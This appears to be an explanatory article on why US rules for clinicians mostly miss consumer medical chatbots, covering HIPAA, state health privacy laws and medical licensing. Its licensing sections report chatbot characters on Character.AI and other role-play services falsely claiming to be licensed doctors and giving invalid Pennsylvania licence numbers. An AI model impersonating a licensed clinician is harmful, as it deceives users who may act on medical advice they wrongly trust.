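# Why consumer medical chatbots fall outside the rules written for clinicians

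## The rules clinicians work under and the assistants people now ask

A general assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, is an AI chatbot that a company offers to the public for any purpose, including medical questions. People give these assistants their symptoms, test results and, since January 2026, whole hospital records, and get answers tailored to their case. In the United States, a doctor who gave the same answers would need a licence, owe the patient a duty of care, have to follow a medical privacy law and risk a malpractice suit. The companies behind the assistants hold no medical licence, and the privacy law mostly does not apply to them. Other laws may apply, depending on who supplies the assistant and what its maker claims about it.

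### What binds a doctor

A woman who takes a blood thinner might ask her doctor whether she can stop it before having a tooth pulled. Stopping raises the risk of a clot, which can cause a stroke in some patients, while continuing raises the risk of bleeding from the socket. The right answer depends on which drug she takes, why she takes it and how much work the dentist has planned.

Doctors advise patients under a state licence. Every state has a medical practice act, which defines the practice of medicine and limits it to licence holders. A state medical board, whose members are mostly doctors, grants licences and hears complaints. It can reprimand a doctor or suspend or revoke the licence, even if no patient has been injured. Careless prescribing can be sufficient grounds.

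Once the woman becomes a patient, the doctor owes her a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure her. Reasonable care usually means what an ordinary sensible person would do. But for doctors, the standard of care, meaning the level of care a court requires, is what a competent doctor in the same field would have done in the same circumstances. Courts usually learn what that is from other doctors' testimony. A stroke alone would not prove that the doctor fell short, but failing to ask why she takes the drug might, if a competent doctor would have asked.

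Under malpractice law, a doctor who breaches that duty can owe the patient damages. The patient has to show that the doctor owed her a duty, fell below the standard of care and thereby injured her. Some states require doctors to carry malpractice insurance, and hospitals commonly require it of doctors who treat patients there. So there is usually an insurer that can pay damages and has a financial interest in how carefully its doctors practise.

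HIPAA, the federal law on medical privacy, protects what the woman tells the doctor and what goes into her chart. It limits whom the practice may show the record to without her permission and requires the practice to keep the record secure.

### What the rules attach to

Each of these rules depends on something other than the advice itself. Medical boards have power over people who hold a licence or pose as licence holders. Malpractice law enforces a duty that arises from the relationship between a doctor and a patient. HIPAA applies to certain kinds of organisation, mainly health plans, most health-care providers and their contractors. Medical device law covers some health software, depending on the purpose the maker declares or otherwise shows for its product.

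A neighbour who tells a woman to skip her pills for a few days is giving advice that a careless doctor might give, but no medical board, privacy rule or malpractice insurer is involved. The same is true of advice in a newspaper column or a home medical encyclopedia.

The medical practice acts come closest to an exception, because they describe activities such as diagnosing and prescribing. But legislatures wrote them with human practitioners in mind, and it is hard to say whether software, or the company that runs it, can practise medicine under these acts.

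There was some logic to regulating licence holders rather than medical advice itself. A rule against all unlicensed medical advice would also cover neighbours and encyclopedias. Until recently, advice based on a patient's own chart nearly always came from somebody with a licence, so rules about licence holders covered most of the advice that people were likely to act on. General assistants can now give such advice without a licence. The law firm Epstein Becker Green compares the new health products with WebMD, the medical reference site that once worried doctors in a similar way. But WebMD showed every reader the same articles, which people wrote and reviewed, while an assistant with access to a medical record writes a personal answer, takes follow-up questions and can make things up. No clinician reviews its replies before they are sent.

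Epstein Becker Green also notes that a licensed provider has professional duties, malpractice liability and regulatory oversight, whereas a consumer's relationship with an AI platform rests "solely" on the contract. That is an overstatement, since the firm itself later names federal and state consumer protection law and state privacy law as possible constraints. The contrast does hold for the four rules above, because no part of a doctor's professional regime automatically applies when someone asks a general assistant a medical question.

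### How many people ask

OpenAI publishes the largest usage figures. In January 2026, over 230 million people worldwide were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). The company based that figure on its own analysis of de-identified conversations. By 23 July, the weekly count had passed 300 million, a rise of roughly 30%, according to the company's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026).

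These are OpenAI's counts of its own users, and the category is broad. Its examples range from understanding a lab result to building a healthier routine. The totals do not show how many people asked something like the blood-thinner question, where a wrong answer could put someone in hospital.

Independent figures are smaller and older. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 survey by KFF, a health policy research organisation, in which about one in six American adults said they consulted an AI chatbot for health information at least once a month. That is over 40 million people. The survey predates every product that can read a medical record.

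Chen and colleagues also ran a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. They offered randomly chosen patients a chatbot before their appointments, and 17 percent of those patients used it. Younger patients, men, people with jobs and first-time visitors were more likely to use it.

Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription, against a baseline of 87%, and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test, against a baseline of 23%. If the whole effect came from the patients who opened the chatbot, their prescription rate fell by 27 points and their testing rate rose by 16. The effects may differ in size in American clinics. Still, this was a randomised trial, and it shows that what a chatbot tells patients can change what they are prescribed even when they see a doctor, which the woman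 with the blood thinner may not do.

In the conversation logs, the chatbot attached cautions to about 70% of its general mentions of medication and nearly 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to developers' fear of liability, since a bad drug recommendation exposes the developer, while the patient and the health system pay for an unnecessary test. The pattern fits that explanation, but ordinary medical caution about a patient nobody has examined would produce a similar one. Chen and colleagues describe the chatbot's built-in cautions as self-imposed substitutes for formal regulation. A company can change its own cautions, unlike a medical board's rules.

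### What users can connect

OpenAI announced ChatGPT Health on 7 January 2026 as a separate space inside ChatGPT. Users could link their medical records through b.well, a company that connects health data from many providers, along with Apple Health and apps such as MyFitnessPal and Function, a lab-testing service. OpenAI said it was meant to support medical care and was "not intended for diagnosis or treatment". At first, OpenAI admitted only a small group from a waitlist. People in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom could not join, and the medical-record connection worked only in the US.

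Anthropic followed on 11 January with Claude for Healthcare, a set of tools mainly for health-care organisations, and added connections for individuals. According to Anthropic, US subscribers to its paid Pro and Max plans could link lab results and health records through beta connectors for Function and HealthEx. Links to Apple Health and Android's Health Connect were to follow that week. According to Fortune (2026), HealthEx is a startup that lets patients see all their electronic records in one place and control who gets them. Anthropic's product lead said typical questions were what a lab result means and what to bring up with a doctor.

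In November 2026, Anthropic's head of health, Syed Mohiuddin, thought health AI could already help with administration but would need more complete records and stronger validation before it could act for patients, as Deans (2026) reported in *Anthropic's health lead puts paperwork ahead of autonomous care decisions*.

OpenAI moved faster on the consumer side. On 23 July it opened the feature, now called Health in ChatGPT, to US users aged 18 and over on the web and on iPhones, including free users. The record connection now reached hospital systems that use Epic and Oracle Health, two large suppliers of electronic records, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI added Android phones and Mac computers in November, according to Ubergizmo's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Health To Mac, Android, And More Platforms*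 (2026). Faisal (2026), in *ChatGPT Health Comes to Android*, adds that the feature also works with Dots, OpenAI's proactive agents, which can use connected health data to offer reminders and suggestions. It remains limited to adults in the United States.

The July version also lets ChatGPT draw on connected records in any conversation, with the user's permission. It might check an allergy while helping to pick a restaurant. In January, OpenAI had promised that health information would never flow back into a user's other chats. OpenAI changed the policy because more than 70% of early users' health conversations happened outside the dedicated space.

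At launch in July, ChatGPT asked before each such use unless the user chose otherwise. Since September, according to OpenAI's *Health in ChatGPT* (2026), new connections have followed the user's general plugin setting. The default is "Allow low-risk actions", the third of four options that run from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions".

OpenAI may also have changed its promise about training. In July the company said it would not train its foundation models on connected records, or on conversations that draw on them, whatever the user's settings. Faisal reports that since the November expansion, the user's training setting determines whether OpenAI can train on conversations that refer to connected data. One article on a small site is weak evidence for such a large change.

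OpenAI tells hospitals that Health in ChatGPT is not for clinical use and that it will not sign a business associate agreement for the product, the contract HIPAA requires before a contractor handles patient data for a hospital. It directs them instead to ChatGPT for Healthcare and ChatGPT for Clinicians. On 3 September 2026, OpenAI announced tools that let health-care organisations connect ChatGPT to authorised patient records (Broderick, 2026, *OpenAI announces new tools that connect ChatGPT with authorized patient records*). In November it added agents that can operate a hospital's software (OpenAI, *More ways to move care forward with ChatGPT for Healthcare*). OpenAI can therefore sell closely related technology to hospitals and consumers on different terms.

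### One question, three versions

The woman taking the blood thinner can now ask her question without a doctor. In each of three invented versions of this case, the same model gives the same reply, that she can stop the drug three days before the extraction.

In version A, she has connected her hospital record to a general assistant through her own account. The assistant can read her prescription, the diagnosis behind it and her recent blood tests. The record may be out of date, since OpenAI warns that a drug can stay on the medication list after the patient has stopped taking it. Her agreement is with the AI company, and the hospital's only part was to release the record when she signed in and consented.

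In version B, her hospital supplies the model under a contract with the AI company, and she uses it through the hospital's patient website. The model reads the same record. The hospital chose the model, put its own name on it and told her she could use it for questions about her care.

In version C, she uses an app where people talk with invented characters, and she asks one that says it is a doctor. The character has access only to what she types, not to her record, and the company presents its characters as entertainment.

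Because the words on her screen are identical, any difference in the company's legal position has to come from the arrangement around them. Five bodies of American law could bind the company:

1. Privacy law. HIPAA binds a covered entity (a health plan, a clearinghouse or a provider that bills electronically) and a business associate, which handles patient data on a covered entity's behalf. Is the AI company either of these?
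2. Licensing. Does the company, or its assistant, practise medicine under a state's medical practice act, and does it matter if the assistant claims to be a doctor?
3. Device law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. Whether an assistant counts turns on its intended use, the purpose the law takes its maker to have.
4. Consumer protection. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) polices unfair and deceptive business practices and enforces a rule on breaches of health data that fall outside HIPAA. Has the company misled the woman or mishandled what she shared?
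5. Injury suits. If she stops the drug and has a stroke, can she recover damages, either because the company owed her a duty of care or because the law treats the assistant as a defective product?

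## Is the company bound by medical privacy law?

Whether HIPAA covers a company depends first on what the company is and whom it works for, not on how sensitive its data is. A company can hold a complete hospital record and still fall outside the law. That is almost certainly the case in version A, where the woman connects her record to a general assistant through her own account.

### Is the company a covered entity?

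HIPAA directly binds three kinds of organisation, listed in eCFR's *§ 160.102 Applicability*: health plans, health-care clearinghouses, and health-care providers that send health information electronically as part of certain standard transactions. An AI company that sells a chatbot does not insure patients or pay for their care, so it is not a health plan. Nor is it a clearinghouse, a business that converts billing data into standard formats.

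Whether the company is a "provider" is a closer question. *§ 160.103 Definitions* (2020), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines a provider as any person or organisation that "furnishes, bills, or is paid for health care" in the normal course of business, and health care includes counselling or assessment about someone's physical or mental condition. Telling a patient that she can stop her blood thinner three days before an extraction could fit those words. In its policy statement *On Breaches by Health Apps and Other Connected Devices* (2021), the FTC read similar language to make the developer of a health app a provider, though only for its own breach rule, which covers companies outside HIPAA.

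HIPAA covers a health care provider only if it also transmits health information electronically in one of the standard transactions, which are mostly dealings with insurers, such as submitting a claim or checking a patient's coverage. An AI company that charges a subscription, or nothing at all, sends no claims. HIPAA doesn't cover a doctor who takes only cash and never deals with insurers electronically, for the same reason.

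HIPAA's history explains this condition, which looks arbitrary as a privacy rule. Congress passed HIPAA in 1996 partly to standardise electronic insurance paperwork, and the privacy rules grew out of that project. If an AI company opened an online clinic that billed insurers, the clinic would be a covered entity from its first electronic claim.

### Does the company handle data for a covered entity?

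An organisation that is not a covered entity can still be a business associate. The Code of Federal Regulations defines a business associate as a person or company that creates, receives, maintains or transmits protected health information on behalf of a covered entity, for a function that HIPAA regulates. The definition includes anyone who offers patients a personal health record on a covered entity's behalf. It also includes subcontractors, so an AI company cannot avoid HIPAA by supplying its model through a software vendor that handles a hospital's data.

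In version B, where the hospital supplies the assistant through its patient website, the AI company meets this definition because the hospital has hired it to receive the woman's record and generate replies about her care. The business associate agreement that HIPAA requires limits what the company may do with the data and obliges it to protect them and report breaches. The Office for Civil Rights, the part of the US health department that enforces HIPAA, can then investigate and penalise the company as well as the hospital.

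Whether a company is a business associate under HIPAA depends on the work it does, not on whether it has signed an agreement. In MedCity News' *Privacy Expectations in Consumer AI Tools*, Nirmal Vemanna, who works for the data company Tealium, attributes a business associate's duties to signing the agreement. But a company that did the same work without signing would still be a business associate, and both it and the hospital would be breaking the rules. Health in ChatGPT is outside HIPAA because OpenAI runs it for its users and not for their hospitals. OpenAI's refusal to sign an agreement for the product does not by itself keep it outside.

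HHS, the US health department, applies the same reasoning to suppliers of electronic records. A supplier is a business associate when it runs a hospital's record system. If it also sells its own app in an app store, as a separate line of business, it has no HIPAA liability for what the app does with records that patients send to it. HIPAA can therefore cover one of a company's products and not another, even if both run the same model. A Startup Fortune article, excerpted in EPIC's *OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health and quietly moved your medical records outside HIPAA* (2026), states that OpenAI is neither a covered entity nor a business associate. This is true for the consumer product, but OpenAI is a business associate when it works for hospitals under agreements of this kind.

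In version A, the hospital and the AI company exchange data. HHS says that helping a patient get her own record, at her request, does not make an app developer a business associate, even if the developer has accepted the hospital's terms for connecting to its system. A doctor's recommendation would not change this unless the practice had also engaged the developer to provide the service. In version C, she asks an invented character who claims to be a doctor, so no covered entity is involved.

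### How the record leaves the hospital

In version A, her record starts inside HIPAA and ends outside it, and federal law drives most of the journey.

HIPAA gives patients a right to see and copy their records, and to have an electronic copy sent to an app they choose. Since a 2020 court ruling, the right to have a copy sent to somebody else has covered only electronic health records, according to HHS's *Important Notice Regarding Individuals’ Right of Access to Health Records*. Patients can still ask for their paper files and upload them themselves.

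The 21st Century Cures Act, a 2016 federal law, adds to the pressure on the hospital to release records. It prohibits information blocking, meaning practices likely to interfere with access to electronic health information, unless another law requires them or an exception applies. The act also led to standard interfaces through which apps can request records, so a patient no longer needs a clerk to copy them onto a disc. By February 2026 the government's portal had received over 1,600 complaints of information blocking, according to *The New(ish) Architecture of Consumer Health and Artificial Intelligence*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

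When the woman picks an assistant, signs in to her hospital account and approves the connection, the hospital generally has to send her record if it can readily produce it in the format the app uses. HHS says a hospital cannot refuse because the app will share the data for research or store it unencrypted. HIPAA no longer protects that copy once the assistant receives it, and the hospital is not liable if the assistant's maker later misuses or loses it.

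When a patient shares hospital records with ChatGPT Health, the hospital's own copy stays under HIPAA. Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, has warned that sharing records with ChatGPT Health "would remove the HIPAA protection from those records", but this is true only of the copy OpenAI receives.

A new HIPAA rule will make the transfer faster. HHS published it on 19 November 2026, and it takes effect on 19 January 2027, according to *Department of Health and Human Services*, a review by GAO, Congress's audit office. Pennic (2026) reports in *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* that hospitals will have 15 days instead of 30 to meet a request for records, with one possible 30-day extension, and must send electronic copies to patients' apps for free. They have until mid-July 2027, 180 days after the effective date, to comply.

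The rule also defines a "personal health application" for the first time, as a consumer-directed app that no covered entity or business associate manages. An assistant connected to a user's health records seems to fit this definition. The definition recognises such apps as places records can be sent, but does not make their makers subject to HIPAA's duties.

Paula Stannard, who heads the Office for Civil Rights, said she was "convinced" the rule would improve data sharing and the coordination of care, according to Hughes (2026) in *Updated HIPAA privacy law sets rules for sharing health data with apps*. Kristen Valdes, the founder of b.well, which connects hospital records to ChatGPT, also welcomed it. In Health Data Management's *New HIPAA rule strengthens patients’ access through personal health apps* (2026), she and Lisa Bari asked for more, including simpler identity checks and records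 that AI can use. The case for these changes is good because patients have long struggled to get their own records. But each improvement in access also makes it easier to move a record out of HIPAA's protection, and the Future of Privacy Forum doubts that patients always know which protections they lose.

### What the woman loses and what replaces it

The differences between the two copies of her record are mostly about who can hold the company to account.

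| | The hospital's copy | The assistant's copy |
|---|---|---|
| Use and sharing | HIPAA limits the permitted uses. Selling the record requires her written authorisation. | The company's terms and privacy policy set the uses, subject to state law and the FTC. |
| Security | HIPAA requires specific kinds of safeguard. | The company chooses its safeguards, and the FTC can act against poor ones. |
| Breaches | The hospital must notify her and HHS. | The FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule may require notice. |
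| Subpoenas in a lawsuit | The hospital generally needs a court order, or evidence that the other side has tried to notify her or to get a protective order. | The ordinary rules for obtaining evidence apply. |
| Enforcement | HHS can investigate and fine the hospital. | HHS has no power over the company. The FTC, state officials and sometimes users can act. |

Startup Fortune stresses that OpenAI can update its terms at any time, and that no federal rule like the one for hospitals stops it from selling a diagnosis to an advertiser. Federal law can still apply to health data outside HIPAA, and the FTC has acted over such data against GoodRx, a drug-discount service, and BetterHelp, an online therapy company. But those cases depended largely on what the companies had told their users, whereas a hospital needs the patient's authorisation to sell her record whatever its privacy notice says.

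The companies' promises therefore matter more than a hospital's would. The Future of Privacy Forum reports that some AI companies offer isolated storage and separate memories for health data, which earlier health apps seldom did. Vemanna adds that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised not to train models on users' health data, and that OpenAI describes extra encryption for health conversations. These measures protect users if the companies keep their promises, and the Future of Privacy Forum expects regulators to enforce such public statements.

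Companies can easily revise their privacy promises. OpenAI's January promise to keep health information out of other chats lasted only until July. A hospital that wanted to loosen one of HIPAA's limits would have to persuade HHS to change the regulation.

The record also contains information about people who never agreed to share it. If the woman's chart mentions that her mother had a stroke, the AI company receives that information about her mother too. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that ordinary consent forms are written as if the data were about only one person, and that records can also identify doctors and other staff.

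### State laws that reach further

European data law protects health data no matter who holds it, and some American states have moved partway towards that approach. The company's obligations to the woman therefore depend heavily on where she lives.

Washington's My Health My Data Act, passed in 2023, is the broadest of these laws. It covers companies of any size that decide how to collect and use consumer health data and that do business in Washington or aim products at people there. Consumer health data means information that can be linked to a person and identifies their past, present or future physical or mental health, including anything the company infers. If a general assistant infers from a question about blood thinners that the user has an irregular heartbeat, that inference is consumer health data.

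Under the act, a company needs consent to collect more health data than the requested service requires. It needs separate consent to share more than the service requires, and a signed authorisation to sell the data. People can also have their data deleted. The act exempts information that HIPAA already protects, so it would apply in versions A and C but not to the hospital's data in version B.

The consent requirement may also limit model training. The Future of Privacy Forum argues that if courts read "necessary" narrowly in laws of this kind, companies may be unable to train models on uploaded health data, regardless of what they have promised. A company could reply that improving its model is part of providing the service. That argument is weak for connected records, since an assistant can explain a blood test without training on it.

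Washington's attorney general and individuals can both enforce the act through the state's Consumer Protection Act. Most other states with consumer privacy laws do not give individuals this right to sue. Individuals who sue have to show an injury to their business or property, which is difficult when the harm is embarrassment or a loss of privacy.

California took a different approach. Its Confidentiality of Medical Information Act was written for health-care providers, insurers and their contractors, but the legislature later widened the definition of a provider. It now includes a business that offers consumers software designed to maintain medical information, if the purpose is to let them manage that information or to help diagnose, treat or manage a condition. Such a business counts as a provider only under this act, not under the state's licensing laws.

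A feature that stores a user's hospital records and explains them comes close to being software designed to maintain medical information. The company could reply that it designed a general-purpose assistant and that storing records is incidental. That reply was more persuasive before companies built dedicated health features. It would still help the company in version C, since an entertainment app that keeps chat logs is hard to describe as designed to maintain medical information.

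If the act applies, a Californian whose records a company negligently releases can sue for $1,000 without proving financial loss. But California's appeal courts have required evidence that an unauthorised person actually viewed the information. The attorney general and local prosecutors can also seek civil penalties.

Virginia has a health privacy law too, Texas protects genetic data, and several states have general privacy laws that treat health data as sensitive. A company may have to comply with many of these laws for a single assistant. In a state with none of them, the woman can rely only on the company's promises and the FTC.

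### Should HIPAA cover chatbots?

In *The Most Honest Health Conversations May Be Those the Law Doesn't Protect* (MedPage Today, 2026), Henry Bair, a resident physician at Wills Eye Hospital in Philadelphia, describes a patient who had spent weeks discussing her headaches with ChatGPT. She had told it about her stress, her sleep, a family history of brain aneurysms and her fear that she was dying, which was more than she had told any of her doctors. Bair argues that patients are more candid with chatbots than with doctors, even though the law protects what they tell doctors and mostly does not protect what they tell chatbots.

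Bair cites a KFF poll in which a third of American adults had used AI for health information in the past year. Four in ten of those users, or about 13% of all adults, had uploaded personal medical information such as test results. In the same poll, 77% of the public were concerned about the privacy of medical information given to AI tools.

The simplest remedy would be to make the companies covered entities. The information is the same as in the hospital's files, and federal law requires the hospital to hand it over, so it seems strange that federal protection ends when the hospital complies. HHS already has investigators, penalties and decades of guidance. A federal rule would also give people in states without a health privacy law a minimum level of protection.

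Bair supports the principle but rejects this mechanism. HIPAA was written for insurers, clearinghouses and providers, and is notoriously complicated even for them. Its drafters did not anticipate a system that infers things about someone's health from how they write over many sessions.

Some of HIPAA's specific rules would also fit chatbot companies poorly. HIPAA lets covered entities use patient data for treatment, payment and "health care operations" without asking the patient. Health care operations include assessing quality and developing the business. Those permissions suit a hospital, but an AI company might use them to justify improving its products with people's conversations, which is more than OpenAI and Anthropic have said they do with health data. HIPAA also gives patients no right to have their records deleted, because hospitals need to keep them, but a chatbot user might reasonably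 want a conversation erased.

A rule would also have to specify which conversations it covers. A rule limited to dedicated health features would miss many health conversations, since early users of ChatGPT Health had most of theirs elsewhere in ChatGPT. If the rule covered every chatbot, hospital procedures would apply to conversations about recipes and homework unless the company first separated out the medical ones, which would itself involve analysing what people say about their health.

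Bair proposes a new federal law for any platform that receives or generates sensitive health information, whether or not it presents itself as a health tool. The law would strictly limit secondary uses of that information, give users a right to deletion, require notice of breaches and ban targeted advertising based on health disclosures unless the user expressly consents. This fits chatbots better than HIPAA does, but the company would still have to recognise health information when it received it. Bair does not say who would enforce the law.

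It is unclear how strongly the public would push for either reform. Nayan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Users' Security, Privacy, and Trust Concerns in Healthcare AI Systems*, classified 6,514 posts about the risks of health-care AI from 14 medical communities on Reddit. About 32% were mainly about human oversight and 30% about safety, compared with 3.5% about HIPAA and under 1% about sharing data with third parties. This is weak evidence about chatbot users, because the communities included clinicians and only 18% of the posts concerned AI that patients use themselves. Still, it suggests that the worry people report in polls may not be the one they raise unprompted.

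HIPAA does not let patients sue, so extending it would also leave the woman without a remedy of her own. She could complain to HHS, which might fine the company, but any claim for damages would have to rest on state law, as it does now.

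## Is the assistant practising medicine without a licence?

An AI company that stays outside HIPAA could still break a medical practice act through what its product tells people.

### What the acts forbid

New York defines practising medicine as diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease, pain, injury, deformity or physical condition. Texas's definition covers diagnosing, treating or offering to treat a disease, but only if the person publicly claims to be a doctor or charges for the service. Pennsylvania's act, as the law firm Cooley (2026) quotes it, describes medicine as an art and science that aims at "the cure of diseases and the preservation of the health of man". The act forbids anyone but a doctor to practise medicine, claim to practise it, use a title that suggests authority to practise, or otherwise claim that authority.

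Telling a patient to stop her blood thinner three days before a tooth extraction changes her treatment. If an unlicensed person told her this in New York, a court could readily call it treating her. In Texas, the answer might depend on whether she pays for the assistant. If her account is free and the assistant never claims to be a doctor, its reply falls outside the state's definition of practising medicine. If she pays a monthly fee, the state could argue that the company charges for medical advice, and the company would answer that she pays for access to a general product.

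Medical practice acts apply to persons. Software is not a legal person, but a company usually is, and Pennsylvania law counts corporations as persons unless the context shows otherwise. So a board that objects to a chatbot's replies has to argue that the company practises medicine through its product. The company could not get a licence itself, because boards grant them to people with medical degrees. Many states also bar corporations from practising medicine, and *States Confront Oversight Of Medical Chatbots While FDA Stands Down* (Becker, 2026) notes that chatbot cases may trigger those rules.

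A company could break a medical practice act if its chatbot claims to be a doctor, or if the chatbot does a doctor's work by giving advice, even without claiming to be one. Impersonation is easier to prove, and a state medical board has already gone to court over it.

### Pennsylvania's case against Character.AI

Character.AI is a site where people talk with invented characters, mostly made by other users. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine sued Character Technologies, the company that runs the site. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) is based on one conversation.

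A state investigator in Harrisburg opened a free account, searched for "psychiatry" and found many chatbot characters. He chose "Emilie", whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told it he had been feeling sad, empty, tired and unmotivated. The character brought up depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment. When he asked whether it could do the assessment itself, to see if medication might help, it replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor".

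The character also claimed a medical degree from Imperial College London, seven years in practice and registration in the United Kingdom. When the investigator asked whether it was licensed in Pennsylvania, it said yes and gave a licence number, PS306189, which is not a valid medical licence number in the state. By 17 April, users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times.

The board is seeking a court order to stop this, not damages, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Pennsylvania Targets AI Chatbot for the Unauthorized Practice of Medicine* (2026). The act does not require it to show that anyone was injured. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) describes the suit as the state's first against a bot's owner over medical content. The board mainly argues that giving a false licence number is itself unauthorised practice, so it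 can win without proving that any of Emilie's advice was wrong.

Character Technologies replies that its characters are fictional, that users create them, and that every chat has a prominent notice that users should treat what a character says as fiction. As the law firm Dechert describes part of this argument, a user who knows the conversation is fictional cannot reasonably claim to have relied on it. That would matter in a suit by an injured user, but it matters less here because the board does not have to show that anyone was injured or believed the character.

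The company has a better argument about what "holding out" means. An actor who plays a surgeon on television does not hold himself out as a surgeon, since the audience knows he is acting. The board can answer that the chatbot, unlike the actor, replies to people who describe their own symptoms. The investigator also asked a question about the real world, whether the character was licensed in his state, and got a false answer. But the description had cast him as Emilie's patient, so the company can say that his question was part of the fiction.

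The board's position looks strong on the licence number but weaker on the title, because if the word "doctor" in a character's description were enough, every medical drama on the site would be unlicensed practice. Cooley warns companies that rely on disclaimers that a regulator can use one as evidence that the company knew the law.

It also matters who wrote the chatbot's words. In *Health Chatbot Disputes Spark Questions Of Oversight* (Payne, 2026), Randi Seigel, a lawyer at Manatt, Phelps & Phillips, calls the case novel because a user generated the character that presented itself as a clinician, which she says raises the question of how closely a developer must police its users. The user's contribution seems to have been small, though. A user can write "Doctor of psychiatry" in a description, but the company's own model produced the claim to a Pennsylvania licence and the licence number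 during the investigator's chat.

Reportedly, no court has ruled on any of this, and the company may soon have a different owner. It filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) attributes the filing to "legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". Bankruptcy freezes most lawsuits against a company but not a state's enforcement of its regulatory powers, so the board can still seek its order.

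It is less clear whom the order would bind. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) names Smirks and Pangs Acquisition as the buyer, with a bid of over $32 million for the platform, including its brand, apps and AI models. The bankruptcy court has scheduled a hearing on the sale for 7 and 8 December. The medical practice act would apply to a new owner immediately, but the board might have to bring that owner into the case or sue again.

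Other states have tried to settle the matter through Character.AI's bankruptcy sale. Forty attorneys general filed a notice in the case on 14 October, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), a summary of the notice by the small site Bot Mutiny, says they want any buyer to remove characters that present themselves as therapists, doctors or lawyers. The states had been negotiating terms with the company but had not reached agreement when it filed for bankruptcy.

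### Kentucky's suit and a reporter's test

Kentucky's attorney general had sued the same company and its founders on 8 January 2026. That complaint is mostly about children. According to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. legal risks for use of chatbots in health care* (2026), it alleges that some of the chatbots gave minors mental health advice without a professional degree. Kentucky relies on consumer protection law, so it can treat the missing degree as part of what makes the product harmful or misleading, without having to show that a chatbot practised a profession. Bot Mutiny reports Kentucky's claim that the company's own records showed more than 21.6 million American accounts by March 2025, over 2.1 million of them with a declared age under 18.

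In June, Spotlight PA (2026), a Pennsylvania news organisation, repeated the state's investigation of Character.AI on other companion and role-play services. Its reporter picked a ready-made doctor or wrote a description to create one, listed invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis. Characters on Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI gave false Pennsylvania licence numbers when asked.

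ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini did not claim to be licensed in the same test. *As Pennsylvania Cracks Down on AI, Multiple Chatbots Continue to Pose as Doctors* (White, 2026) reports that a Replika character at first refused to give advice and recommended a health-care provider. The character gave a licence number only after the reporter told it that it was a doctor.

The test was one reporter asking leading questions, so it cannot show how often ordinary users encounter a chatbot that falsely claims to be a doctor. It does show that Emilie was not the only chatbot to claim a false licence. It also shows that the impersonation theory can do little about general assistants. Pennsylvania's case closely matches version C, where the character says it is a doctor, but in version A the assistant reads the woman's hospital record and tells her to stop her drug without mentioning a licence.

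### Advice without the pretence

To bind the company in version A, a board would have to argue that the reply itself is medical practice. New York's highest court faced a similar question about law in 1967, when it refused to treat *How to Avoid Probate!*, Norman Dacey's book of legal forms and instructions, as the unlawful practice of law. The book addressed the public, and Dacey had no relationship with any particular reader. The same reasoning protects a medical encyclopedia.

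Software that adapts to its user is harder to defend on that ground. In 1999 a federal judge in Texas held that the publisher of Quicken Family Lawyer, a program that drew up wills and contracts from a customer's answers, was practising law without a licence, and barred the program's sale in the state. Within months the Texas legislature exempted legal software sold with a conspicuous statement that it is no substitute for a lawyer. This made the publisher's disclaimer a defence, and an appeals court threw out the injunction.

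A general assistant personalises far more than that program did. Cooley draws the line between a chatbot that offers generic tips on managing stress and one that asks about symptoms, offers a diagnosis or recommends treatment. The reply in version A falls into the second category. OpenAI's statement that its health feature is not intended for diagnosis or treatment would not settle the matter, because medical practice acts mainly concern what a person does for a patient.

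Still, a board has good reasons to hesitate. A ruling that individual advice from software is medical practice would be hard to limit, since it might cover a reply about a headache as well as one about a blood thinner. The remedy in Pennsylvania's act is an injunction, and an order to stop giving medical advice would cut off the many people who use an assistant to understand a lab result. When eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, they relied on their consumer protection laws instead, accusing the company of harming children and deceiving adults (Phillips, 2026, *Multiple states suing OpenAI, claiming its ChatGPT harms children, deceives adults*). Some private plaintiffs have pleaded unlicensed practice in injury suits.

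In Version B, the hospital supplies the assistant. The contract settles the privacy question, but the licensing question is no easier. Doctors may delegate some tasks to unlicensed staff they supervise, but no clinician reads the model's reply before the woman does.

Utah has gone furthest in treating a chatbot's work as medical practice, and it did so to permit that work. In January 2026 its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy began a pilot in which a chatbot from the company Doctronic evaluates patients and renews prescriptions for roughly 190 drugs that treat conditions such as high blood pressure and diabetes. The state legislature had given the office power to suspend state rules temporarily for such experiments. Payne quotes the office's director, Zach Boyd, as saying that this flexibility extends to the law on practising medicine. A company needs an exception only if the law might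 otherwise apply, so Utah's arrangement implies that a chatbot renewing prescriptions might ordinarily count as practising medicine without a licence.

Utah's medical licensing board thinks the exception was a mistake. In April it wrote to the office, saying that nobody had asked for its input and that the programme should stop immediately. It argued that each renewal requires someone to reassess the patient, adjust the dose and watch for side effects and new drug interactions. The office refused, replying that it had consulted doctors and that a doctor oversees renewals in the first phase.

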